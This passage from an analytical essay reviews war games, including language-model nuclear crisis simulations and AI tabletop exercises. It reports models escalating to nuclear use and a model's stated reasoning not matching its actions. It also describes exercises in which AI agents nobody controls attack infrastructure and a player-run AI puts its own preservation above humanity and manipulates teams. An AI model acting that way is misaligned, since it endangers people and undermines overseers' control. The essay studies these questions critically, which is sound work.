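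The link between cyber attacks and air strikes may not be causal. The researchers decided at random which teams had an exploit, but each team chose whether to use it. An aggressive team might have chosen both the cyber attack and the air strikes without either leading to the other. Random assignment supports only a comparison between teams that were given an exploit and teams that were not, and that comparison is less clear because some teams invented their own.

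Schneider and colleagues call the game "quasi-experimental". They kept the script, briefings and timing the same, but the players and settings changed from place to place. In the first scenario, seven of the twelve teams in Argentina put their nuclear forces on alert, while none of the seven at Tufts University did. This gap is much wider than any between the four conditions. The conditions were also unevenly spread at some sites, so a comparison within each site would be more convincing than the pooled percentages.

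### Players, invented countries and low stakes

Critics objected to online experimental games before Reddie and Goldblum had published their results. In a 2019 exchange in *Science*, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues challenged the group behind SIGNAL in *Applying wargames to real-world policies*. Reddie and Goldblum cite them among those who doubt that ordinary people can stand in for senior policymakers, but reply that education, occupation and claimed expertise made a negligible difference to nuclear use in SIGNAL. They also point to other research that found little evidence of a gap between elites and the public.

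The reply does not settle the matter, because Mechanical Turk participants who report a background in national security are not cabinet-level officials, and Pauly found a large gap between officials and students. SIGNAL's results are also mixed. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to fire first, but games with more players from national security jobs saw more high-yield use. In the International Crisis Wargame, about half of the teams in the second scenario had a self-described nuclear expert, as did six of the nine that used nuclear weapons. Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, so these are only correlations, and with so many traits to examine, a few will look important by chance.

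Players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of SIGNAL games, while 9 per cent of teams used them in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. SIGNAL players decided alone and were trying to score points. Players in the International Crisis Wargame acted as a cabinet and had to persuade their colleagues, and one reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for pushing to use the arsenal. They also had only one move per scenario, compared with five rounds in SIGNAL. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Both experiments can be sound in their comparisons between conditions, but neither can be used to estimate how often real governments would use nuclear weapons.

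Low stakes can also distort the comparisons between conditions. If real fear of losing one's arsenal grows with each false alarm, three hours of play with a pamphlet may not produce enough fear to make any team strike first, whatever its condition. Players need less imagination to use an exploit, which is simply an attractive option on their list. This asymmetry could produce the main result of the cyber experiment even if real leaders feared their own weaknesses far more than players do. Schneider and colleagues do have evidence that players paid attention, since 97.5 per cent of them answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of respondents to an identical survey. Players must understand a danger to fear it, but a game can produce understanding much more easily than fear.

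Both teams invented their countries to stop players from acting out a familiar conflict, but this worked only in part. When Schneider and colleagues asked, 59 per cent of players said they had thought of a real country, though the answers ranged from India and Pakistan to Venezuela. Since conditions were assigned at random, these associations should not favour one condition over another. But they mean the average result may combine quite different reactions. A Pakistani officer thinking of India and an American student thinking of Crimea may respond to the same exploit in opposite ways. Reddie (2024) lists the choice between real and invented countries among the hard and imperfect decisions designers face, along with how complex to make a game and whether playing on a board or a screen matters.

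*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game about a US-China crisis in which human teams randomly received different information about the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, wants many more such experiments, with and without AI advice for the people making nuclear decisions.

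Experimenters could still investigate whether an enemy stops after a limited nuclear strike, the question Proud Prophet left open. They could randomly vary the size of the first strike, or the message sent with it, and record whether the other side fires back. The International Crisis Wargame had no opponent to reply. Players in SIGNAL did face opponents, and its games continued after the first nuclear attack. Reddie and Goldblum analysed whether players fired and who fired first, but they did not analyse what made a nuclear exchange stop.

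## Nuclear crises played by language models

Schneider and colleagues needed 580 people and eleven locations for a single experiment. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can play both sides of a crisis cheaply and write out its reasoning before every move. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that this allows hundreds of runs in hours instead of dozens over months. A model can also start each run with no memory of the last one, which avoids William Jones's problem of returning players who have learned from earlier games.

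As with the Taiwan games, though, extra runs cannot correct a bias that all of them share, such as a model's tendency to fire.

### Early comparisons with people

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises the first widely cited study, a simulation in which all five language models escalated, in some cases to nuclear use. The simulation included no human teams, so nobody could tell whether people would have done the same.

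*Human vs. Machine* compared language models with people, though in a game without nuclear options. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams of six. An American carrier group faces a swarm of Chinese militia boats, and between the first and second moves a new American AI weapon misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

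These counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the human teams. The researchers counted an action as a match if they found no statistically significant difference, and 48 human teams are too few to reveal moderate differences. GPT-3.5 had the best score, yet it opened fire on the Chinese boats more often when its briefing included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

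The simulated discussions were a bigger failure. The researchers describe the "farcical harmony" among the players, and telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. Simulated players who always agree cannot reproduce the arguments that decided the White House games of 2016.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Their developers have since replaced all three with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 was already out of date when the study began. *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out that its successor appeared months before the other two models did.

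Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn had three stages. A model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides acted simultaneously.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their original positions. The other 21 rose in severity from diplomatic protest through conventional war to limited nuclear use, threats against cities and all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a score, such as 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out attack, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

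He reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) and strategic nuclear threats in 16 (76 per cent). In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for forty turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
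| 450 or higher ("tactical use") | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher ("strategic threat") | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The label "tactical use" is misleading, because it covers every action scoring 450 or more, and two of those are threats. Claude once chose the threat against cities, which scores 850, because doing so meant "staying below actual nuclear use". The 95 per cent of games counted as reaching tactical use may therefore include some in which no player used a nuclear weapon.

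The totals also include accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even an announcement, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher, never lower. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of these accidents and objects to their inclusion in Payne's totals for each model. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne acknowledges that in the two accidental cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other.

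Payne also examined what happened after a nuclear strike. After a move scoring 450 or more, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases, or 14 per cent, though he gives 18 per cent elsewhere in the paper. The game's rules gave players little reason to stop, so this result may not answer the question left over from Proud Prophet.

### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Every game had a winner, including those that ended with a nuclear attack on a capital.

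No model chose any of the eight concessions, a result Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring makes it less puzzling. Unlike the CSIS and MIT games on Taiwan, this game had no settlement to negotiate, so a model that conceded would usually lose ground and get nothing in return.

The scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". This makes Payne's most interesting result, the effect of deadlines, harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, including the one about a first strike and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the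 deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

Other work suggests that deadlines may have an effect. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler game in which 65 per cent of runs ended in war. When the models knew that the game would end after exactly ten periods, every run ended in war. When they could communicate, the figure fell to 42.5 per cent.

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result from Payne's. Their models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute, wrote their own moves and set their own aims. The crisis ended without war, even when the researchers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. When they instead gave Red the explicit aim of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Assigned aims may therefore explain the difference from Payne's result, but League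 and Dawson ran each version too few times to establish this.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), a much larger study, found very little nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers to questions about nuclear policy from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options for a real nuclear-armed state. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its recommendations, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

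The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. A game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because decisions in a game depend on one another. The scoring, the scenarios, the accidents and the continuing contest could all help to explain the large gap that remains between 47 and 95 per cent.

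### A model as the red team

Payne's models played each other, but in November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game between a model and people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model at the time, playing Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

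The model kept up the pressure for five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged video of the boarding. This split the attachés between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. The model also made mistakes that a specialist would have avoided, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

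The model never made a nuclear threat. The Russia experts who reviewed the game thought the model was too logical and measured, and lacked the theatrical risk-taking they associate with the Kremlin. But the organisers' instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model's caution is therefore no better evidence about Russia than the aggression in Payne's games is about nuclear powers in general.

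The game showed that an inexpensive program can give experienced officers something difficult to argue about, which may be enough for training or for finding flaws in a plan. Whether the program does this as well as a human red team is unknown, because no human team played Russia in the same scenario.

### Evidence about people or about models

Panda and Reddie think treating games between models as war games is a category error. In their view, a war game is a way to study human judgement. Players bring professional habits, private beliefs and attitudes to risk formed over a career, and a game without people has none of these.

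Payne's 780,000 words of recorded reasoning show what a model wrote before it acted, but not whether the writing determined the action. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its restraint was failing, then continued to act with restraint. Human players' explanations are also unreliable, as those of Red's players may have been after the BETA game, but they are at least evidence about people.

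The objection is right about forecasting. The officials in Pauly's games rarely used nuclear weapons, but they played under different rules from Payne's models, so comparing the two doesn't measure how models differ from officials. A fair test would give Payne's game to experienced officials, with the same scenarios and scoring. If the officials used nuclear weapons as often as the models did, the rules would be the likely cause of that use, whereas restraint would show that the models are poor substitutes for officials. In a stricter test, researchers would publish the models' results first, as predictions of what human teams would do and how changes to the scenario would affect them. Accurate predictions would justify using models to explore designs before paying for human games, but would show only that models can predict how people act in games.

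Panda and Reddie also argue that models escalate because of the published writing they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private meetings, so those doubts never reach the training texts. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after the first few strikes.

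This explanation is plausible, but it needs a test that it could fail, because it has been used to explain both aggression and restraint. Wolfe attributes ChatGPT's caution to the texts it learned from, arguing that broad training produces reasonable, consensus-like answers. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the kind they prefer, and that the deadlines then overcame this restraint. Panda and Reddie misreport him as blaming that stage for escalation.

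*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changes only the language in which models reason, because Japanese texts may carry stronger associations with restraint. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. This supports the view that training texts matter, although the language could also affect how well a model reasons or how closely it follows its safety training.

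League and Dawson propose an experiment to test their explanation that escalation comes from the goals a game sets. A few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model would be enough. The researchers would vary whether the model receives a goal or sets its own, and whether it chooses its moves from a menu or writes them freely. If escalation largely disappeared without an assigned goal, earlier studies would have measured the effects of their own rules. If it persisted in every variant of the game, the model's training would be the more likely cause. Goals and training may also work together, since a model told to win may draw on what strategists have written about how to win.

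The best reply to Panda and Reddie is that data about models is useful even if models do not resemble people. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. If models advise or act in a real crisis, their behaviour becomes part of it, and a government needs data about how they behave. League and Dawson would therefore redefine war games as a way of studying decision-makers, human or not.

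The reply is sound, but it makes some results more useful than others. Payne's models played leaders competing for territory, whereas an adviser answers questions from officials who can ignore it. The questions in Jensen and colleagues' study are closer to advice, and their most worrying result is that the models answered inconsistently. They asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and neither in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see.

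Rautenbach's proposed games with and without AI advice could show whether such advice would change human players' decisions. A third group of teams could receive the same advice attributed to a human staff officer, to show whether players defer to the machine or find the argument persuasive. The experimenters would need to use the system that officials actually have, with its instructions and documents, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

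## AI crisis tabletop exercises

Rautenbach's proposed games would study AI as an adviser in a nuclear crisis. Other organisers ask people to rehearse a crisis that AI causes, such as a cyberattack by programs that nobody controls. Like nuclear strategists, they lack real cases to study, because no government has yet faced such a crisis on a national scale. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, also favour games because they think the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, are too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through particular incidents instead, so they think officials should practise responding to them.

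### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried a role play about AI strategy in July 2017. They played it without fixed rules until 2019, when a five-day workshop in Oxford turned it into a structured game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) dates the game's origin to 2018 and draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

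The players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two represent states, typically the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret. For example, Microsoft might sign a treaty against risky research but continue it privately. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using each team's budget and its scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

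A chart called the technology tree shows which advances lead to which. One branch covers AI that works with language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Nobody plays the AI, and its pace of development depends on the tree, the teams' research choices and the facilitator, who can also introduce a breakthrough from outside. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams do so, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe.

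The facilitators noticed recurring patterns. Espionage and cyberattacks were common, and companies stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. The players representing China and its technology company often sat at one table and planned together, although the organisers had presented them as separate teams. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side winning it. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and hastily drafted ones often collapsed in the closing minutes.

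Gruetzemacher and colleagues present some of these patterns as insights that policymakers need to hear, but the rules produced at least one of them. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments took the initiative, then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. They also conclude that very few companies and states can steer AI, which is hard to test in a game with four teams. In early free-form games they tried adding actors who neither conducted advanced research nor governed it, and these had little influence on the outcome, but the facilitators were deciding what each actor's moves achieved.

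Behaviour that the rules did not dictate is more informative, such as the merging of the Chinese teams, though this mainly shows how the players imagined China. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, while eight were played entirely online. The late attacks may be partly due to the games' approaching end, because a team that attacks just before the end does not have to face the response, as in the last round of SIGNAL.

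Dice rolls are part of the game's rules, so the odds of disaster are evidence of how dangerous the designers think advanced AI would be. This limits what can be inferred from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' observation that in virtually all the games the survival of humanity depended on a roll, "something that we should all find unacceptable". The facilitators also did not all determine whether a system was safe in the same way.

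The written record of the 43 games is incomplete. Facilitators filled in a form after 17 of them, describing the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes, and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter. For the 2024 paper, three facilitators reread their own forms, listed their impressions, and grouped them with a colleague who had not run any of the games. They mostly describe how often something happened in phrases such as "most games". Pauly's archives were also incomplete, but he could at least check some of the Pentagon's after-action reports against transcripts of what players said.

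Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and may have pushed its stories in particular directions. These three also compared notes between games, so their impressions are not independent. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the play more realistic, but it also meant that many players arrived with views about the dangers the game was meant to explore. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

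Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Levine's warning that plausible scenarios can come to seem probable applies here. The facilitators may be right, but their change of mind is not additional evidence that they are. They describe the game as primarily educational, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre where some of them work, presents it as a way for decision-makers to test their assumptions. Both aims are easier to defend than the paper's advice to governments.

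### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has returned to crisis gaming on a large scale. Girven, a member of its team, counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Each run lasts two hours, and the players don't need to prepare. They usually represent the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the discussion. The players hear a briefing on the crisis, discuss courses of action and recommend a response, then do the same after the crisis has changed, usually for the worse.

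RAND has published several after-action reports under the shared title *Infinite Potential*. In these reports, Smith and colleagues describe a scenario about loss of control. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a race with China, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-made virus.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What mattered most to the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support | Whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage |
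| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls | Who was responsible |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Earlier warning of biological threats |

The organisers wrote the AI's behaviour in advance. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread around the world and take over factories regardless of what the players recommended in the first turn, and they neither explain themselves nor reply to messages. The exercise is therefore closer to a script than to free play, with no live opponent to surprise the players. Players proposed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but no rule or control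 team determined whether these would have succeeded.

The most useful finding was that the players' preferred response depended on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States should try to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents were acting alone, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both. The organisers had withheld the culprit's identity, so players predictably asked for it, but the conflict between the two responses does not depend on how realistic the AI was. A planner can confirm it by comparing the two plans. The players also identified steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

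The list of things players wanted is less informative. RAND's notetakers recorded the capabilities and plans that players asked for or implied they needed, and the analysts turned these into seven capabilities and five "playbooks". Players didn't have to pay for any item or give up one to get another. As with the forces that players requested in RAND's games of the 1960s, a planner should treat each item as something to check. For example, players in only one of the four runs raised the need for a secure way to communicate if attackers have compromised the telephone network, but a government can find out fairly easily whether it has one.

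The four groups were also very different. According to the published breakdown, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Eleven of the 17 officials played together in the last run, while the third run had one official and nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues say how many runs raised a particular point but often not which ones, so readers cannot tell whether the officials reacted differently from the analysts, which would be worth knowing given Pauly's comparison of officials with students. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion.

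In Two Moonshots, players' advice followed from what they believed about the technology. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American research or hold back China's, while those who worried most about the danger to humanity wanted an understanding with Beijing, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. The exercise shows that the policy disagreement rests on a disagreement about AGI. More runs would not settle the disagreement about AGI, because the answer depends on facts about AI that the players do not have.

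Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", although he also calls the accumulated runs a growing empirical base on how people reason about AGI. Smith and colleagues have a promising idea for turning the runs into such a base. They propose running Robot Insurgency again, giving players some of the missing capabilities, such as a quick way to trace the attack, to see how much these help. If RAND assigned the capabilities at random, as Schneider and colleagues did with cyber exploits, it could learn which change players' decisions. It would still need some form of adjudication to learn whether the decisions were any better.

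### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe ran the same kind of exercise with the governments of Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a national cabinet.

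In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released a model that anyone could download, with the same capabilities and few safeguards. The government had been able to pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that had no effect on copies of the competitor's model already in circulation.

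Early in the exercise, the officials got stuck on whether they were facing a national crisis or an unusually severe set of incidents for the cybersecurity agencies to handle, which took time away from their response. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis. In Schelling's later Berlin game, an agreement of that kind mainly became another source of argument among the players. Thresholds may still help if they are simple enough to apply, but the officials would have to repeat the exercise with thresholds in place to find out.

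They also disagreed over whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They were clearer about communication, and thought specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad public warnings or silence. Their other priorities included reviews of how exposed government systems were, faster international arrangements, and better information from developers, which governments could demand in return for public money.

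Another priority was the ability to evaluate AI models independently, because in the crisis the cabinet had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. The scenario included this problem from the start, and one of the organisers is an institute whose work is evaluating AI models. The recommendation may well still be right, and a government can check whether it has staff who can do such evaluations without deciding how likely the FlowGPT crisis is.

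Because people direct the attacks in this scenario, the organisers did not have to guess what an AI would want, and they had less to invent. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools, including DeepSeek's Chinese models, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The campaign was much smaller than a national emergency, but investigators can learn from it how criminals actually use such models.

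### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems help to build better ones and surpass human abilities by the end of 2027, runs an exercise in which a player takes the part of the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recounts playing the AI in a game with about a dozen players. Others played the US President and a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety.

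A member of the *AI 2027* team ran the game. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which AI advanced at the speed set out in the scenario. Adler played an AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. It was not evil, but it would choose its own preservation over the good of humanity if it had to. He then had to pursue those values with steadily growing powers, though he pointed out that a real system would soon be smarter than "plain old Steven Adler".

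A human playing the AI can deceive the other teams or exploit their quarrels, which RAND's silent agents cannot do. But the player can only use ideas that a clever person could think of in half an hour, so the facilitator has to decide how well those ideas would work for something much cleverer. If the facilitator is generous, the AI can talk almost anybody into almost anything. One participant in a different game doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

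That participant had played two versions. In the first, the US government was competent, very worried about AI and determined to lead an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, China had that role but had little to offer an American government that did not share its fears, and the AIs won easily. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. The two games illustrate how much depends on the attitudes that organisers assign to governments before play begins, but they cannot establish which country's support matters more, because they were also played differently.

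The exercise and the published scenario also influenced each other. The forecasters held roughly 25 tabletop exercises while developing the scenario, according to a teaching guide also called *AI 2027*. The scenario then set the pace of AI development in later exercises, such as Adler's. If players in those games find that AI outruns every attempt to govern it, they have learned something about what would follow if the forecast came true, but they have not confirmed the forecast, because it was an input to the game.

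The organisers have changed the starting point at least once. An early version opened in April 2027, just after a US company had built a superhuman programmer and China had stolen a copy. The version in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, opens in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee, and adds roles for the press and public.

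Outsiders know fairly little about how the games work. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* asked for volunteers, and one person who offered to help asked whether anybody had written up the rules, since the published summary had so few. Accounts by players such as Adler supply some of the missing detail, but players tend to write about games that impressed them. Adler says the games are meant to help people learn to navigate rapid AI development if it happens, which is a teaching aim.

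Others have borrowed the format. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version for leaders of the animal welfare movement. It had four rounds over three hours, and the roles included governments, AI companies and meat producers. The organisers ran the original once to learn how it worked, then wrote their own starting scenario, which they called amateur forecasting.

### Other exercises, and whether any of them changed policy

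Governments and legislators have taken part in several other exercises. In the spring of 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because these are becoming more plausible. A day of discussion can reveal which scenarios would catch a government unprepared, but evidence that they are becoming more plausible has to come from outside the exercise, because that depends on the technology.

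The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about Chinese AGI in which players represented China as well as American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. The players struggled to work out how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate. RAND's *Two Moonshots* deals with a similar subject, but only from the American side. Having someone play China allows for the misunderstandings that Schelling valued, though the intelligence players receive still depends on the organisers.

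DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports that in July 2026 CSIS also asked members of Congress to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. AI in that exercise was a weapon under a government's control, so the exercise belongs with the Taiwan games as much as with those on loss of control.

Very little public evidence shows that any of these exercises has changed a plan or a policy. Smith and colleagues identify many things that the US government might build, but no plan or budget that it changed because of Robot Insurgency. No public record resembles Ball's 1964 letter, in which a senior official cited a particular war game against a particular proposal. Current officials who make policy for their agencies did play in RAND's exercises, and, like Weinberger after Proud Prophet, they may have acted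 on what they learned without recording why. The European sessions are recent, and there would be evidence of their influence if a government adopted an escalation threshold and credited the exercise. So far, the best-documented effects are on the opinions of people who already worked on AI, such as Adler and the Intelligence Rising facilitators.

Exercises run by AI companies may lead to laws more directly than any others. Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately playing out the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable.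 Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI after such an event but would face serious obstacles, including the economy's dependence on AI investment and the models that anyone can already download. Much of the work is educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the proposals that politicians will consider after the first catastrophe. Curi's account does not include the rules of these exercises, the number of runs or what the players did. A legislator would need all three to judge how much of a resulting proposal the company already believed before the exercise.

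## What the games can establish and what carries over to AI exercises

The public records of the nuclear games have gaps much like those in Curi's account of the AI companies' exercises. The table compares ten games or series by who played, how often, who or what decided the results, what outsiders can read, whether anyone used nuclear weapons, and what people did with the outcome.

| Game | Players | Runs | Adjudication | Records open to outsiders | Nuclear use | Use made of the result |
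|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND mathematicians, 1954–55 | Mostly mathematicians | Several | Fixed rules | Archive papers, but no playable recordings | Yes, in several runs | RAND treated the game as educational |
| RAND social scientists, 1955–56 | Area specialists, later also diplomats | 4 | Referees' judgement | Archive papers | None | An analysis of sharing nuclear weapons with allies |
| Berlin, 1961 | Officials and strategists | At least 2 | Control team's judgement | Some move papers and players' memories | None | Practice in signalling |
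| SIGMA, 1964 | Officials, some very senior | 2 | Control team's judgement | Final reports | None | Ball cited the April game against bombing |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | More than 200, reportedly including the secretary of defense | 1 | Control team and damage models | A report with the course of play blacked out | General nuclear war, according to participants | Disputed |
| White House, 2016 | Two groups of senior officials | 2 | Unknown | Interviews only | A scripted Russian strike, to which one group replied in kind | Commentary on Ukraine in 2022 |
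| Taiwan series, 2024 | 85 professionals | 15 | Probability tables and a damage model | A report on every run | Strikes in 8 runs, general war in 3 | An argument against a larger US arsenal |
| SIGNAL | Specialists and members of the public | 425 | Fixed rules | Published results and rule book | In 73% of games | Evidence on low-yield weapons |
| International Crisis Wargame | 580 people in 115 teams | 115 | None, since teams had no opponent | Published results | 9 of 97 teams in the second scenario | Research on cyber attacks |
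| Payne's tournament, 2026 | Three language models | 21 | A fixed program | Published results | 20 games reached the nuclear level | Debate over AI advice in crises |

Journalists have repeatedly retold Proud Prophet and the White House games, although these are the most poorly documented games in the table. Nuclear use was common in the three games whose results were determined entirely by fixed rules, and absent from the games of the 1950s and 1960s in which referees or a control team judged the moves. But none of the fixed-rule games had senior officials as players, so the table cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the players.

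### Hard to start or hard to stop?

Schelling could not get a war started in his Berlin games, and the players in Proud Prophet could not stop one. Both results can be true because they concern different events. The chance that a crisis ends in general nuclear war is the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon, multiplied by the chance that general war follows. If those chances were 5 per cent and 60 per cent, for example, nuclear war would be hard to start and hard to stop, and the chance of general nuclear war would be 3 per cent.

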